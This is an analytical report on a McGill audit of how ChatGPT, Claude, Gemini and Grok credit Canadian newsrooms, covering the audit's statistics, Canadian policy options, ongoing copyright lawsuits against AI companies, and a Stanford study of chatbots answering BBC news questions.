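Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business, listed its article on the audit in its newsletter, *The Daily Digest* (2026). The headline called all four chatbots bad at crediting news outlets and ChatGPT "the worst (at least in this study)". Below it, the newsletter quoted the audit's sentence that ChatGPT "almost never credited the originating newsroom". The audit's text gives 1% and 16% only as the ends of a range, but the article assigned them to ChatGPT and Claude, according to a partial Chinese translation by tianjiancmp, *【譯見】AI模型註記新聞來源這一點做得很爛*.

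By the measure Nieman Lab used, the headline is correct, but the margin is small. The percentages correspond to one or two credits for ChatGPT, eight or nine for Gemini, ten for Grok and 22 or 23 for Claude. Claude clearly gave more credits than ChatGPT. The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini is six to eight answers, about the smallest a statistical test could detect in samples of this size.

The measure also works differently across the chatbots, because it counts outlets that appear only in the citation data, and the researchers describe only Claude and Gemini as returning such data in structured form. Gemini named a Canadian source of any kind in the text of only three answers (2%), so at least five of its credits to the originating outlet must have been in the citation data alone. Gemini and ChatGPT were therefore about equally bad at crediting the originating outlet in the text of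 their answers. The policy brief is wrong to describe the whole 1% to 16% range as naming "in the response text".

The rule could also have missed some of Gemini's credits. Gemini's citations link to a redirect address on a Google server and put the real site's domain in the title field. Bridgman and Owen say they checked those titles when counting links, but they don't say whether the search for outlets' names recognised a title such as "thestar.com" as the Toronto Star.

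Gemini was by far the worst at naming any Canadian source. Nieman Lab asked Bridgman which model handled news most "correctly". In tianjiancmp's translation of his emailed reply, he called the question hard because each model behaved differently. He said ChatGPT had the best interface for showing recent news, with citations in the text and links to click. He said Gemini was the most effective at replacing a visit to the source while hiding what the source was.

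He also said Claude cited Canadian outlets most often, at about 61%, against 8% for ChatGPT and 3% for Gemini. These figures seem to be for answers without web search, because the ChatGPT and Gemini figures match the audit's training-data test. In that test, 8% of answers from ChatGPT's economy model mentioned any outlet, and 97% of answers from Gemini's economy model cited nothing. If the figures are for answers without web search, nearly all of the Claude answers counted in the 61% advised checking CBC or The Globe and Mail, since Claude named an outlet as its source in under 1% of answers.

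### When a missing credit is a failure

The crediting rates make the chatbots look somewhat worse than they were. A chatbot has no reason to credit the Star, for example, if it didn't use the Star's article, but the rates include such answers. About a third of the answers to generic questions contained none of the original article's distinctive reporting, and many of the others may have drawn on another outlet's account of the same events.

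Crediting rates remain low even after leaving out the answers with no distinctive reporting. Among answers that covered the article, Claude credited the originating outlet at most 23% of the time, Grok at most 12%, Gemini at most 8% and ChatGPT at most 3%. These upper limits assume that every credit in the table belonged to such an answer. The policy brief gives 1% to 16% as the rate for these answers, but the audit's chart shows crediting as a share of all 560 answers.

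The audit can't distinguish between the remaining cases. Claude may have used Toronto Life's report and credited it accurately, in which case the Star got no credit, or it may have used the Star's article and misled the reader by crediting Toronto Life. GPT-5.2 sorted the answers into full attribution, outlet only, vague, none and misattribution, but Bridgman and Owen do not report how many fell into each group.

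### What a link does without a name

A publisher wants a link to its own site because it can earn money from the visit, and a link to a competitor doesn't help it. A reader deciding whether to believe a claim about a cancelled condo project mostly needs to know who reported it, and can get that from the newsroom's name without leaving the chatbot.

Few readers follow the links. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. People's accounts of their own habits are not very reliable, and someone who clicks once a month could truthfully say yes. In Chapekis and colleagues' browsing data, people clicked a source in Google's AI Overviews on 1% of visits to pages with an overview. In the column the Local News Initiative reprinted, Bridgman suggested that the links may mostly be "a credibility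 building exercise", there to reassure readers that sources exist.

Many of the links also went to sites other than Canadian news outlets. ChatGPT included a web address in more than 90% of its answers, but the addresses often belonged to Wikipedia, Reuters, The Associated Press or American outlets. A link to a Bank of Canada announcement would not count as Canadian news either, though it might be the best source for a question about interest rates.

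The audit separates links from names, a distinction that is clearer in API data than on a screen. An app can display a citation as a button with the outlet's name on it, so a reader sees "CBC" beside a sentence even though the model never wrote the word. Bridgman and Owen searched the answers' text and the data behind them, not the finished page. Gemini's 2% therefore reflects only what the model wrote and may understate how often Gemini app users would see an outlet's name. The researchers did not test what those users would see.

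### What changed when the question named the outlet

The audit found the highest crediting rates when questions named the outlet and ended with "Please cite your sources". For these questions, Claude named the outlet in 97% of its answers, Gemini in 95%, ChatGPT in 86% and Grok in 74%.

These rates are weak evidence that the chatbots can identify a newsroom, because an answer would count if it only repeated the name from the question, even if the chatbot said its search had found nothing.

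The linking rates suggest that something like this happened fairly often:

| Chatbot | Originating outlet credited: generic question, no request | Originating outlet named: question names it, sources requested | Canadian link: generic question, no request | Canadian link: question names outlet, sources requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 16% | 97% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini | 6% | 95% | 69% | 69% |
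| ChatGPT | 1% | 86% | 29% | 59% |
| Grok | 7% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

Claude's rate of naming the outlet rose by 81 percentage points and Gemini's by 89, but neither linked to Canadian news more often than before. At least a third of Claude's answers, and at least a quarter of Gemini's and ChatGPT's, named the outlet without linking to any Canadian news site. Most of these answers should have had such a link if the chatbots had found and cited the outlet's article. In some cases, the software may have missed a correct link to The Logic or The Canadian Press, since the examples that Bridgman and Owen give from their list of 76 sites include the other five outlets but not those two.

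ChatGPT and Grok give better evidence of a real change, since both linked to Canadian news about twice as often and the question contained no web address for them to repeat. But the question now named an outlet and asked for sources, and either change could have caused the increase. Naming an outlet probably directs the search towards its site, whereas asking for sources affects what the model does with the pages it finds.

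Even these links may not have worked or led to the right article, because the software checked only which site they pointed to. GPT-5.2 was supposed to label links as working, broken or invented, but the audit does not report the results. Based on the inputs the audit describes for the coding, the model also could not have opened the pages to check.

Some summaries of the finding omit or misstate how the question was worded. The audit's list of key findings says only that naming reached 74% to 97% "when prompted". The audit's web page says the models were "directly prompted to name the outlet", which the researchers never did. Bridgman and Owen's announcement of the policy brief correctly says that they "named the outlet and asked the same models for citations".

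### Whether missing credit is a design choice

Bridgman and Owen argue that the gap between linking to outlets and naming them "is a design choice" and that AI companies could improve attribution now, without new technical capability. The companies' search systems already retrieve pages with titles and addresses, and the chatbots often link to those pages. Under the right conditions, the chatbots also name outlets in most answers.

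This argument combines the task of naming the site an answer already links to with the task of working out which newsroom did the original reporting.

The results from the generic questions support the researchers well on naming linked sites, and Gemini's are the clearest example. Gemini linked to Canadian news in 69% of its answers and named a Canadian source in 2%, so at least two-thirds of its answers linked to a Canadian news site without naming it. Google could add the name without a better model, because the citation's title already contains the domain. A simple program could turn "cbc.ca" into "CBC News" and print it after the sentence. Whether to do this or leave it to developers who use the API is a product decision.

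The 74% to 97% figures add little to this. A fairer test would keep the generic question and add only the request for sources. It gives the chatbot no outlet's name to copy, and since nothing else differs from the ordinary case, any improvement must come from the request. The researchers ran this test as one of their six combinations of question and request:

| Form of question | No request for sources | "Please cite your sources" |
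|---|---|---|
| Generic | Credited outlet in 1–16%, linked to Canadian news in 29–69% | Shown only in a chart |
| Specific (details from the article, no outlet) | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |
| Direct (names the outlet) | Shown only in a chart | Named outlet in 74–97%, linked to Canadian news in 59–91% |

The chart plots each chatbot's naming and linking rates in all six combinations, but the text gives figures only for the two extremes. Bridgman and Owen write that "all models improved substantially" when users explicitly asked for citations. They don't say whether this refers to generic questions or to those that named the outlet, or how large the improvement was for each type of question. Their case would be much stronger if they had based it on the generic questions that asked for citations.

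If the request alone made ChatGPT credit the originating outlet in, say, half of its answers, ChatGPT must already have had access to that information, and leaving it out by default would almost certainly be a choice. If ChatGPT instead named many more outlets but still the wrong ones, the problem would be in the search. Specific questions that include the request would help distinguish these explanations, because their details should lead a search system to the right story without revealing who published it.

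The ordinary results suggest that search is a large part of ChatGPT's problem. ChatGPT readily named Canadian sources, but a default that made it name them more often would not have made it name the right ones. A system that had found only Toronto Life's report on the Cloverdale story would have to search again, compare dates and determine who had the news first before it could credit the Star. It might then find that another outlet had the story before the Star did.

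Publishers' relations with the AI companies may also matter. The owners of six of the seven outlets in the test, all but The Logic, are suing OpenAI. If those publishers block OpenAI's search crawler, or if OpenAI avoids their pages for legal reasons, ChatGPT would have to rely on other outlets' versions of their stories. The audit did not examine this, but Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a later test of six chatbots, attributes large differences in how often they cited the BBC to scraping policy and licensing. Publishers make some of these decisions, and an AI company can't reverse them by changing how its answers look.

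The evidence therefore supports Bridgman and Owen only on the easier task of getting chatbots to name the sites they use. A rule requiring attribution could achieve that quickly, but getting chatbots to identify the newsroom that did the reporting would be much harder. The policy brief acknowledges part of this difficulty when it says attribution standards would have to define what counts as a source.

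### Which outlets the models mentioned

Bridgman and Owen also recorded which outlets the chatbots mentioned, but published the counts only for the training-data test, which had web search off. The counts cover all 18,134 answers, including those about stories published after each model's cutoff.

| Outlet | Times named as a source | Times recommended |
|---|---|---|
| CBC News | 238 | 1,972 |
| The Globe and Mail | 93 | 1,206 |
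| Radio-Canada | 89 | not reported |
| La Presse | 52 | not reported |
| Global News | 44 | not reported |
| CTV News | 26 | 1,149 |
| Toronto Star | 10 | 133 |
| Montreal Gazette | 1 | 3 |
| All outlets | 761 | 6,845 |

CBC News received 31% of the mentions as a source and 29% of the recommendations. CBC News, The Globe and Mail and CTV News together received 63% of all recommendations. The Financial Post received 25 recommendations, and the Postmedia chain's papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared. The policy brief gives the Toronto Star 11 mentions as a source instead of 10.

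The columns mostly reflect the output of two companies' models. Grok produced 95% of the mentions as a source, or about 723. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together produced about 38, in some 13,600 answers. Claude produced 71% of the recommendations and tended to repeat the same short list of outlets. Of ChatGPT's mentions of outlets, 98% were recommendations. Bridgman and Owen warn that these differences in style make the counts hard to compare between models.

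More mentions did not necessarily mean more credit. The economy models mentioned an average of 0.59 Canadian sources per answer, compared with 0.21 for the flagship models. Claude Haiku 4.5's frequent refusals probably explain much of that difference, because each refusal could include several recommended sources.

Bridgman and Owen conclude that the models favour well-known outlets, while smaller and paywalled ones are largely absent. The claim about prominence fits the counts, but the one about paywalls is less convincing because The Globe and Mail, which came second in both columns, puts much of its journalism behind a paywall. The audit mistakenly lists it among "nationally prominent free outlets".

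The researchers compared how often the models mentioned each outlet with its monthly web visits, using January 2026 estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb. But an outlet that covers more stories should get more mentions, and CBC News probably reported most of the national stories in the sample, while the Montreal Gazette reported far fewer. The researchers had a list of which outlets covered each story, so they could have calculated how often the models mentioned an outlet when it had covered the event.

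In that comparison, Canadian outlets tended to get more mentions than their audience share would predict. This is unsurprising, since all the questions were about Canada and the comparison included foreign outlets with large audiences elsewhere. The comparison does not show whether the Toronto Star got less than its share among Canadian outlets, although the policy brief states that paywalled and regional outlets fell "well below proportional representation".

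These counts don't measure traffic to news sites. The answers went to researchers' software, so no readers could click on links, and with web search off the models had no retrieved pages to link to. The sample gives the four companies equal weight, although far more people use ChatGPT than Grok. Grok's frequent use of "according to CBC News" therefore dominates the table but may reach relatively few readers. A recommendation might lead someone to visit CBC's site, or the person might give up or turn on web search. To find out, researchers would need publishers' records of visits from each chatbot.

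The counts do not show which outlets benefit from web search, where the links appear. The researchers recorded which Canadian sites the chatbots linked to in the web-search test, so they could have produced a ranking by links, which would be more useful to publishers than this one.

### French-language outlets

The policy brief says the models absorbed French-language journalism at rates comparable to English but credited it "at a fraction of the rate". The main evidence is that French outlets appeared in only 10% of responses to French stories.

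The audit gives no comparable English figure for the 10% reported for French outlets, so that number alone can't show a gap between the languages. The policy brief by Bridgman and Owen also words it differently, saying that French outlets "appeared in citations only 10% of the time", which could mean a tenth of the citations rather than a tenth of the responses. The share of answers that cited nothing was almost identical in French and English, and the audit says the lack of attribution "is not a language-specific phenomenon".

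The counts of outlets named as sources allow a rough comparison. There were 1,511 English stories and 756 French ones, so English outlets had twice as many chances to appear. If the English outlets' mentions came from English questions and the French outlets' from French ones, the rates were:

| Outlet | Mentions as a source per 100 stories in its language |
|---|---|
| CBC News | 15.8 |
| Radio-Canada | 11.8 |
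| La Presse | 6.9 |
| The Globe and Mail | 6.2 |

Radio-Canada was mentioned less often than CBC News, its English-language counterpart, but La Presse was mentioned slightly more often than The Globe and Mail. Among the leading outlets, at least, the gap between French and English is smaller than the policy brief describes. Nearly all of these mentions came from Grok, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other chatbots. French outlets may have done worse in recommendations, where the three most-mentioned outlets were all English, but Bridgman and Owen do not give recommendation figures for Radio-Canada or La Presse.

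The evidence of a disadvantage is clearer for other French newsrooms. Le Devoir was a distant third behind Radio-Canada and La Presse. Le Journal de Montréal, one of Quebec's most widely read papers, received only 48 mentions of either kind. This resembles the pattern in English, where the Toronto Star received 143 mentions and CBC News 2,210.

Language may be a bigger obstacle when a chatbot searches the web. In the small trial of the consumer apps, neither ChatGPT nor Claude found the Radio-Canada article, and they found the one from La Presse Canadienne only through English-language syndication. An English site could therefore get the link for a French-speaking newsroom's reporting. Two articles are too few to establish how often this happens. The main web-search test included 40 articles from these two French-language services, enough for a rough estimate, but the audit does not report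 separate crediting or linking rates for them.

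## What ministers, publishers and courts have done since March 2026

Bridgman and Owen released the audit on 16 March 2026, during the federal government's national summit on AI and culture in Banff, Alberta. In a policy brief published the same day, they described four options for the government and acknowledged that each has problems.

### Four options for the government

Extending the Online News Act would build on an existing law. The Act's principle is that technology companies profiting from journalists' work should enter a fair process to settle what that work is worth, and Bridgman and Owen think this probably applies to AI companies too. But the Act's definition of a news intermediary covers platforms that display or link to news, so it may include a chatbot's web-search answers but probably not those the chatbot writes from training.

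The regulations are narrower still, because they cover only search engines and social media services. The cabinet could amend them without a vote in Parliament, but covering answers that chatbots write from their training data would probably require changing the Act.

The government would also need a way to set the price. The Act's bargaining process puts a value on access to news, and Bridgman and Owen see no obvious equivalent for reporting that a company has used to train a model. They offer the $100 million a year that Google pays as a reference point for the scale of payment, but that sum does not depend on how much news Google uses.

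The existing Act may have weakened publishers' control over how AI systems use their work. A parliamentary committee heard testimony that the Act effectively forces publishers to surrender paywalled content to Google's AI systems, according to The Wire Report's *Online News Act undermines outlets' ability to prevent AI scraping, copyright violations* (2025). If so, an extended Act would have to separate payment for links from permission to use articles in AI.

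Another option is for Parliament to settle how copyright applies to training. Bridgman and Owen expect the publishers' lawsuits to produce some answers, but only for the parties to each case. They think Parliament is better placed to write a general rule, though it would have to weigh creators' rights against the drawbacks of restricting AI development. They also ask whether companies should have to disclose their training data. Disclosure would help show which newsrooms' articles the models were trained on, which the training-data test could not do.

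A statutory licence would let AI companies use news articles and require them to pay rates set by a central body. Bridgman and Owen report that policymakers in the European Union, Indonesia and Latin America are developing versions of this for AI training. Small publishers would not need the leverage to negotiate their own deals, and publishers would not have to rely on opting out, which does little once a model has learned from an article. But publishers would lose the right to refuse the use of their articles.

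The money would be hard to divide fairly. If a licence raised $100 million a year and paid outlets according to how often the models named them as a source in the training-data test, CBC News and Radio-Canada would together receive about $43 million and the Montreal Gazette about $130,000. Dividing the money by newsroom staff, as the Canadian Journalism Collective does with Google's payment, protects smaller newsrooms better, but it pays them the same whether or not a chatbot uses their work.

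Bridgman and Owen consider attribution the most achievable option in the short term. An attribution rule would require AI systems to name journalistic sources by default in the answer, not only in its metadata. It would not pay anyone, but they argue that it would reveal how much chatbots depend on Canadian journalism and so strengthen the case for larger measures.

A company could comply fairly easily for pages its chatbot had retrieved, but the rule would encourage models to guess when they answer from training data. Bridgman and Owen leave open whether any regulator already has the power to impose it.

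### What ministers and AI companies said

Culture minister Marc Miller opened the Banff summit by acknowledging "legitimate questions" about copyright, licensing and AI-generated content. Artificial intelligence minister Evan Solomon said there were "real questions" about copyright, ownership and data mining, and that he and Miller were "open to these conversations", paNOW reported.

Miller went further the next day, calling for a "serious conversation" with AI companies and complaining that they had "cannibalized and regurgitated" the news, but he committed the government to very little. Asked about extending the Online News Act to AI companies, he said the issue was whether companies acted responsibly, not whether to open up the legislation. Global News reported that he saw no need to reopen copyright law either, because it "does and should protect" people who create material. He did not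 rule out reform, and said that changing intellectual property law takes years.

Miller's position offers publishers limited help, because even if current law protects them, they can enforce it only by suing at their own expense. AI companies also interpret the law the opposite way. In a federal consultation on copyright and AI that ended in 2024, Google said existing law already exempted training, but it wanted the government to add an explicit exemption. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked for the law to make clear that training does not infringe copyright.

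In May 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a different Canadian lawsuit by saying that the company's models were trained on publicly available data and "grounded in the principles of fair use" (Mach, 2026, *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*). Fair use is an American doctrine that lets a court accept any purpose if the use is fair overall. Canada's fair dealing exception applies only to the purposes listed in the Copyright Act, so a defence that succeeds in the United States might fail in Canada.

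### The case against new rules

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has criticised this kind of legislation since before the Online News Act passed. Geist (2022) objected that the bill treated a mere link as a use of news, which he thought went far beyond any reasonable meaning of "use". Bridgman and Owen now object to the opposite, that the Act's definition is too narrow to cover chatbots.

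Geist set out his views on AI to the House of Commons heritage committee in autumn 2025, several months before the audit. According to the committee's transcript, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Canadian Heritage*, he argued that AI outputs rarely infringe copyright, because they may resemble a source without copying it directly. He said that few lawsuits over training had led to liability, and that the cases so far suggested training often qualifies as fair use or fair dealing. He also warned that making models costlier to build in Canada would drive AI development elsewhere.

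The audit partly supports Geist's argument about outputs, because most of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting did so only partially and in new words. His argument about training was weaker, since no Canadian court had ruled on it. He also cited the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. But the exception for commercial mining lets rights holders opt out, so adopting it would not give AI companies free use of every newspaper.

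Geist warned the committee that requirements to include or promote Canadian content could lead companies to leave it out of their models, much as Meta had removed news in response to the Online News Act. He wanted more Canadian material in training data, through cheaper access, public AI systems and openness about datasets.

An AI company could drop Canadian news sites from its search results quickly, and leave their articles out of later models. Canadians would then get answers that relied more on government pages, Wikipedia and foreign outlets. But the Online News Act led Google to keep carrying news and pay for it. An AI company has at least one reason to do the same, because a chatbot that could not answer questions about Canadian politics would be a worse product for Canadian users. No one knows how much a company would pay to keep Canadian news in its answers.

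Other witnesses at the meeting shared some of Geist's worries but disagreed about the remedy. Nikita Roy, who runs a company that helps newsrooms use AI, said the greatest risk for creators was becoming invisible in AI systems, and asked for transparency, credit and choice. Chip Sutherland, an entertainment lawyer, urged the committee to reject any exemption for data mining and said that using creative work without permission and compensation was "stealing".

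### A strategy without the word "copyright"

The committee sided with the creators. Its April 2026 report recommended an "opt-in consent requirement", under which AI companies could not train on a copyrighted work without prior authorisation. Publishers could then refuse to let their work be used, which a statutory licence would not allow. Small publishers would have to negotiate for themselves unless they formed a collective. The government did not have to adopt the recommendation.

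Prime Minister Mark Carney released the national AI strategy on 4 June. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, described it as high-level and light on timelines and details. The strategy emphasised education and business adoption, and promised to protect workers and children. Its 50 pages do not contain the word "copyright", although Solomon had promised the previous summer that the strategy would address the subject. The government's answer was "stay tuned", according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026).

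Owen called the omission "conspicuous". Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa, had expected the strategy to address copyright because the government had already consulted on it at length. Both spoke to The Canadian Press for its story *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026).

In the same story, Paul Deegan of the publishers' group News Media Canada and Marie-Julie Desrochers, who leads a coalition of more than 50 cultural organisations, asked the government to state, as Australia's had, that it would not create a broad exception for text and data mining. This was a more modest request than a new law. Desrochers said it would help a licensing market develop. That is plausible, since a company that expects Parliament to make training free has little reason to pay for it now.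 But such a statement would not stop a court from deciding that existing law already permits training.

Deegan also suggested requiring companies on the federal supplier list to pledge not to use content without permission, which would put pressure on firms that Ottawa wants to promote. He named Cohere, which the Toronto Star and other publishers are suing in the United States.

In October, publishers were still pressing the government to take a position on AI and copyright. As of early December, the government does not appear to have taken one or to have introduced a bill that would make AI companies pay for news.

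### The lawsuits in Ontario

With no new law, publishers have relied on the courts. Canada's main cases over AI and written work had reached these stages by early December 2026:

| Case | Who is suing | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, Ontario, November 2024 | Large news organisations | Can proceed in Ontario, but no ruling on copyright |
| *VerticalScope v. OpenAI*, Ontario, May 2026 | A company that runs online forums | No ruling on copyright |
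| Claim against Anthropic, Ontario, October 2026 | Most of the publishers suing OpenAI | No ruling on copyright |
| *Clare v. Meta*, Federal Court | Four authors, in a proposed class action | Struck out on 24 November 2026 |

The news organisations suing OpenAI are the Toronto Star and its sister company Metroland, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada. According to their lawyers' page, *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, they allege that OpenAI infringed their copyright, got around technical measures protecting their articles, broke a contract and unjustly enriched itself at their expense.

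The copyright claim depends partly on whether training a model on an article "reproduces" it, which the University of Alberta's *Issues and Selected Commentary Regarding Generative AI* identifies as a key legal issue in the case. Copyright holders have the exclusive right to reproduce a work or any substantial part of it. A company ordinarily has to copy articles to assemble its training text. It is harder to determine whether the trained model also contains a copy, because its weights do not store the article as a file.

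OpenAI first argued that the case belonged in an American court. It said it was not located in Ontario and did no business there, and that the training and web crawling had taken place elsewhere, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court ruled that it could hear the case against six OpenAI companies. The parties had spent two years on jurisdiction when the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

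On 6 October 2026, Postmedia, the Toronto Star's owner Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press also sued Anthropic. CBC/Radio-Canada is not part of that claim. The publishers accuse Anthropic of copying their articles to develop Claude, ignoring their websites' terms of service and bypassing measures meant to restrict copying. They also allege that it still scrapes their sites in response to users' prompts, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). The allegations remain unproven in court, and Anthropic did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

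The two allegations against Anthropic roughly match the audit's two tests. A court could decide that training on an article was lawful but fetching it from behind a paywall to answer a question was not, or the reverse.

VerticalScope, whose sites include the bargain-hunting forum RedFlagDeals, also alleges that OpenAI's answers give Canadians VerticalScope's content "in verbatim, near verbatim, summarized or paraphrased form" and so drive traffic away from its sites. Sana Halwani, a lawyer for both VerticalScope and the news publishers, told Mach that such cases usually move faster than class actions, which face more procedural hurdles. As of February 2026, courts had not certified any of the proposed Canadian class actions against AI companies, according to *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same law firm.

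### Whether Canadian law covers training abroad

A court can have jurisdiction over a company and still find that Canada's Copyright Act does not apply to copying in another country. The copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) called the first Ontario ruling in the OpenAI case important but noted that it had not settled whether the infringement claims fell within the Act's territorial scope.

Eleven days after the Ontario appeal ruling, the Federal Court struck out the authors' claim against Meta because the copying and training behind the company's Llama models had taken place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta has made the same argument.

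The Federal Court's decision does not bind Ontario judges, but it is an obvious precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic to cite. It threatens the publishers' claims about training more than their other claims. A claim for breach of a Canadian website's terms of service does not depend on the Copyright Act, and answers sent to Canadian users have a closer connection to Canada than training on American servers does. In a 2004 case about music on the internet, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Act can apply to a transmission from abroad if it has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada.

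If the publishers' training claims fail on this ground, the web-search test will matter more to their case than the training-data test. A court would not need to decide whether Canadian law permits training on news, and companies could avoid the question by training their models abroad.

No Canadian court has yet decided whether training on news without a licence infringes copyright, whether fair dealing would excuse it, whether a chatbot's paraphrase of an article can infringe, or what an AI company would owe if it lost.

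### How the audit could matter to fair dealing

To qualify as fair dealing, a use must first serve a purpose listed in the Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. It must then be fair. An AI company defending its training would most naturally call it research.

OpenAI could argue that a person asking ChatGPT about the news is doing research, and Supreme Court precedent offers some support. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the court ruled for a library after publishers objected to its photocopying legal materials for lawyers. It gave "research" a broad meaning that included lawyers' work for profit. In 2012 it decided that people listening to song previews in an online music shop were also doing research, because it looked at the purpose from the listener's point of view. The argument suits web-search answers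 better than training, which happens before any user has asked a question.

Bridgman and Owen suggest that their substitution findings bear on whether commercial training falls within the listed purposes. They are more relevant to the second step. The Supreme Court identified six factors for deciding whether a use is fair, and the audit has something to offer on most of them:

| Factor | What a court considers | Evidence from the audit |
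|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user's real aim, including any commercial one | None, since the audit tested answers and not companies' motives |
| Character | How widely the user spread copies | All four companies' models knew about major Canadian events, though the text they learned from is uncertain |
| Amount | How much of the work the user took | 9.5% of answers to generic questions closely paraphrased or reproduced the article, and 57% covered it partially |
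| Alternatives | Whether the user could have managed without the work | The same news was often available from other outlets |
| Nature of the work | Whether it was published or confidential | The articles were published, some of them behind paywalls |
| Effect on the work | Whether the copy competes with the original | 54% to 81% of answers to generic questions covered distinctive reporting, depending on the chatbot |

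The audit could help publishers most on the question of market effect. In the library case, the Supreme Court said that a copy likely to compete with the original may be unfair. It called this factor important but not the most important, and noted that the publishers had offered no evidence of lost sales. The audit also lacks such evidence, because Bridgman and Owen did not measure lost visits or subscriptions. News organisations could provide it from their own traffic and subscription records, perhaps alongside experiments like the one that hid Google's AI Overviews.

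The substitution figures also concern answers that chatbots wrote with web search on. To use these figures to challenge training, publishers would have to show that training itself harmed their market, apart from any harm caused when a chatbot later retrieves their articles.

The figures for individual chatbots are not equally useful in the two news cases, because ChatGPT covered distinctive reporting less often than Claude did. A lawyer for either company would probably point out that the researchers chose articles with a lot of original reporting and that another language model graded the answers.

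Missing attribution may matter less in court than in the public debate. Anyone whose defence is criticism, review or news reporting must mention the source and, if the source gives it, the author's name. Most of the answers in the audit would fail that condition. But the Act does not require attribution for research, the purpose AI companies are most likely to claim, so the 82% figure from the training-data test has little direct bearing on that defence.

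The library case has influenced a ruling on AI in India. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused a news agency's request for a temporary order against OpenAI and found that training ChatGPT's models on news articles was, on a first assessment, fair dealing. Geist (2026) pointed out that the judge based this analysis on the Canadian decision. An Ontario judge could find the Indian ruling persuasive but need not follow it, and the Delhi court said expressly that it was not making a final decision in the case.

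### An American ruling on summaries

The closest ruling on chatbots that summarise the news comes from a New York case, *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Publishers including Condé Nast, McClatchy and the Toronto Star are suing Cohere for, among other things, scraping their articles and producing what they call "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that the summaries took only facts, which copyright does not protect, and differed from the articles in style and length.

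In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim over Cohere's summaries. She found that some of the summaries went beyond repeating facts and closely followed the articles' wording and structure. At that stage she had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, so the ruling means only that a summary can infringe copyright without being a word-for-word copy. She did not decide whether Cohere had infringed or whether fair use would excuse it.

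Canadian copyright also protects how a journalist expresses facts, but not the facts themselves, so a similar argument could succeed in Ontario. But it would not apply to everything the audit counted as substitution. For example, a chatbot could report in its own words that developers had cancelled the first phase at Cloverdale Mall because too few condos sold. That could save a reader from visiting the Toronto Star's site without copying any of the Star's expression. About 57% of the answers to generic questions were at this level of partial substitution. The roughly 53 answers that closely paraphrased or reproduced an article look more like the publishers' examples in New York.

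The American position on training could still change as well. In September 2026, the US government backed OpenAI in its case against The New York Times, according to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). The government's support does not decide the case and has no authority in an Ontario court.

The audit's stored answers could help test the claim about summaries in Canada. GPT-5.2 graded how much of an article's content each answer covered, not how much of its expression the answer copied, and the rule that flagged four matching words is too crude to measure that copying. A lawyer would need to compare the 53 closest answers with the articles for wording, structure and the order of facts.

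## What later tests and the Quebec election showed

Two American studies of chatbots and news came out in May 2026, two months after the McGill audit. In October, days after the Quebec election, Bridgman and Owen told members of Parliament where ChatGPT had got its voting advice during the campaign. As of early December, nobody appears to have repeated the audit on newer models, so it is unknown whether current chatbots credit Canadian newsrooms any better. But the later work gives some idea of what chatbots do when they can't use a story from the newsroom that reported it.

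### Questions about the day's news

For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked six models about stories the BBC had just published (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each day they collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services, which publish in English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers over the 14 days.

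Every question had five possible answers and was about a detail from one article, such as which city hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The models could search the web and were told to cite their sources.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers citing any web address | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
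| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

These scores are high partly because the models could choose from a list. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. With web search off, the models still picked the right option for 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions, although the events happened after their training cutoffs. Random guessing would get 20% right. The models presumably beat that by using background knowledge and clues in the questions, as in McGill's training-data test.

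Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six services and 79.3% for Hindi. The models write Hindi fluently, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a model that found an English shipping site answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

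This kind of mistake was common in every language. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% came from searches that found nothing useful and 33% from searches that found a related page with different details. When a model found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

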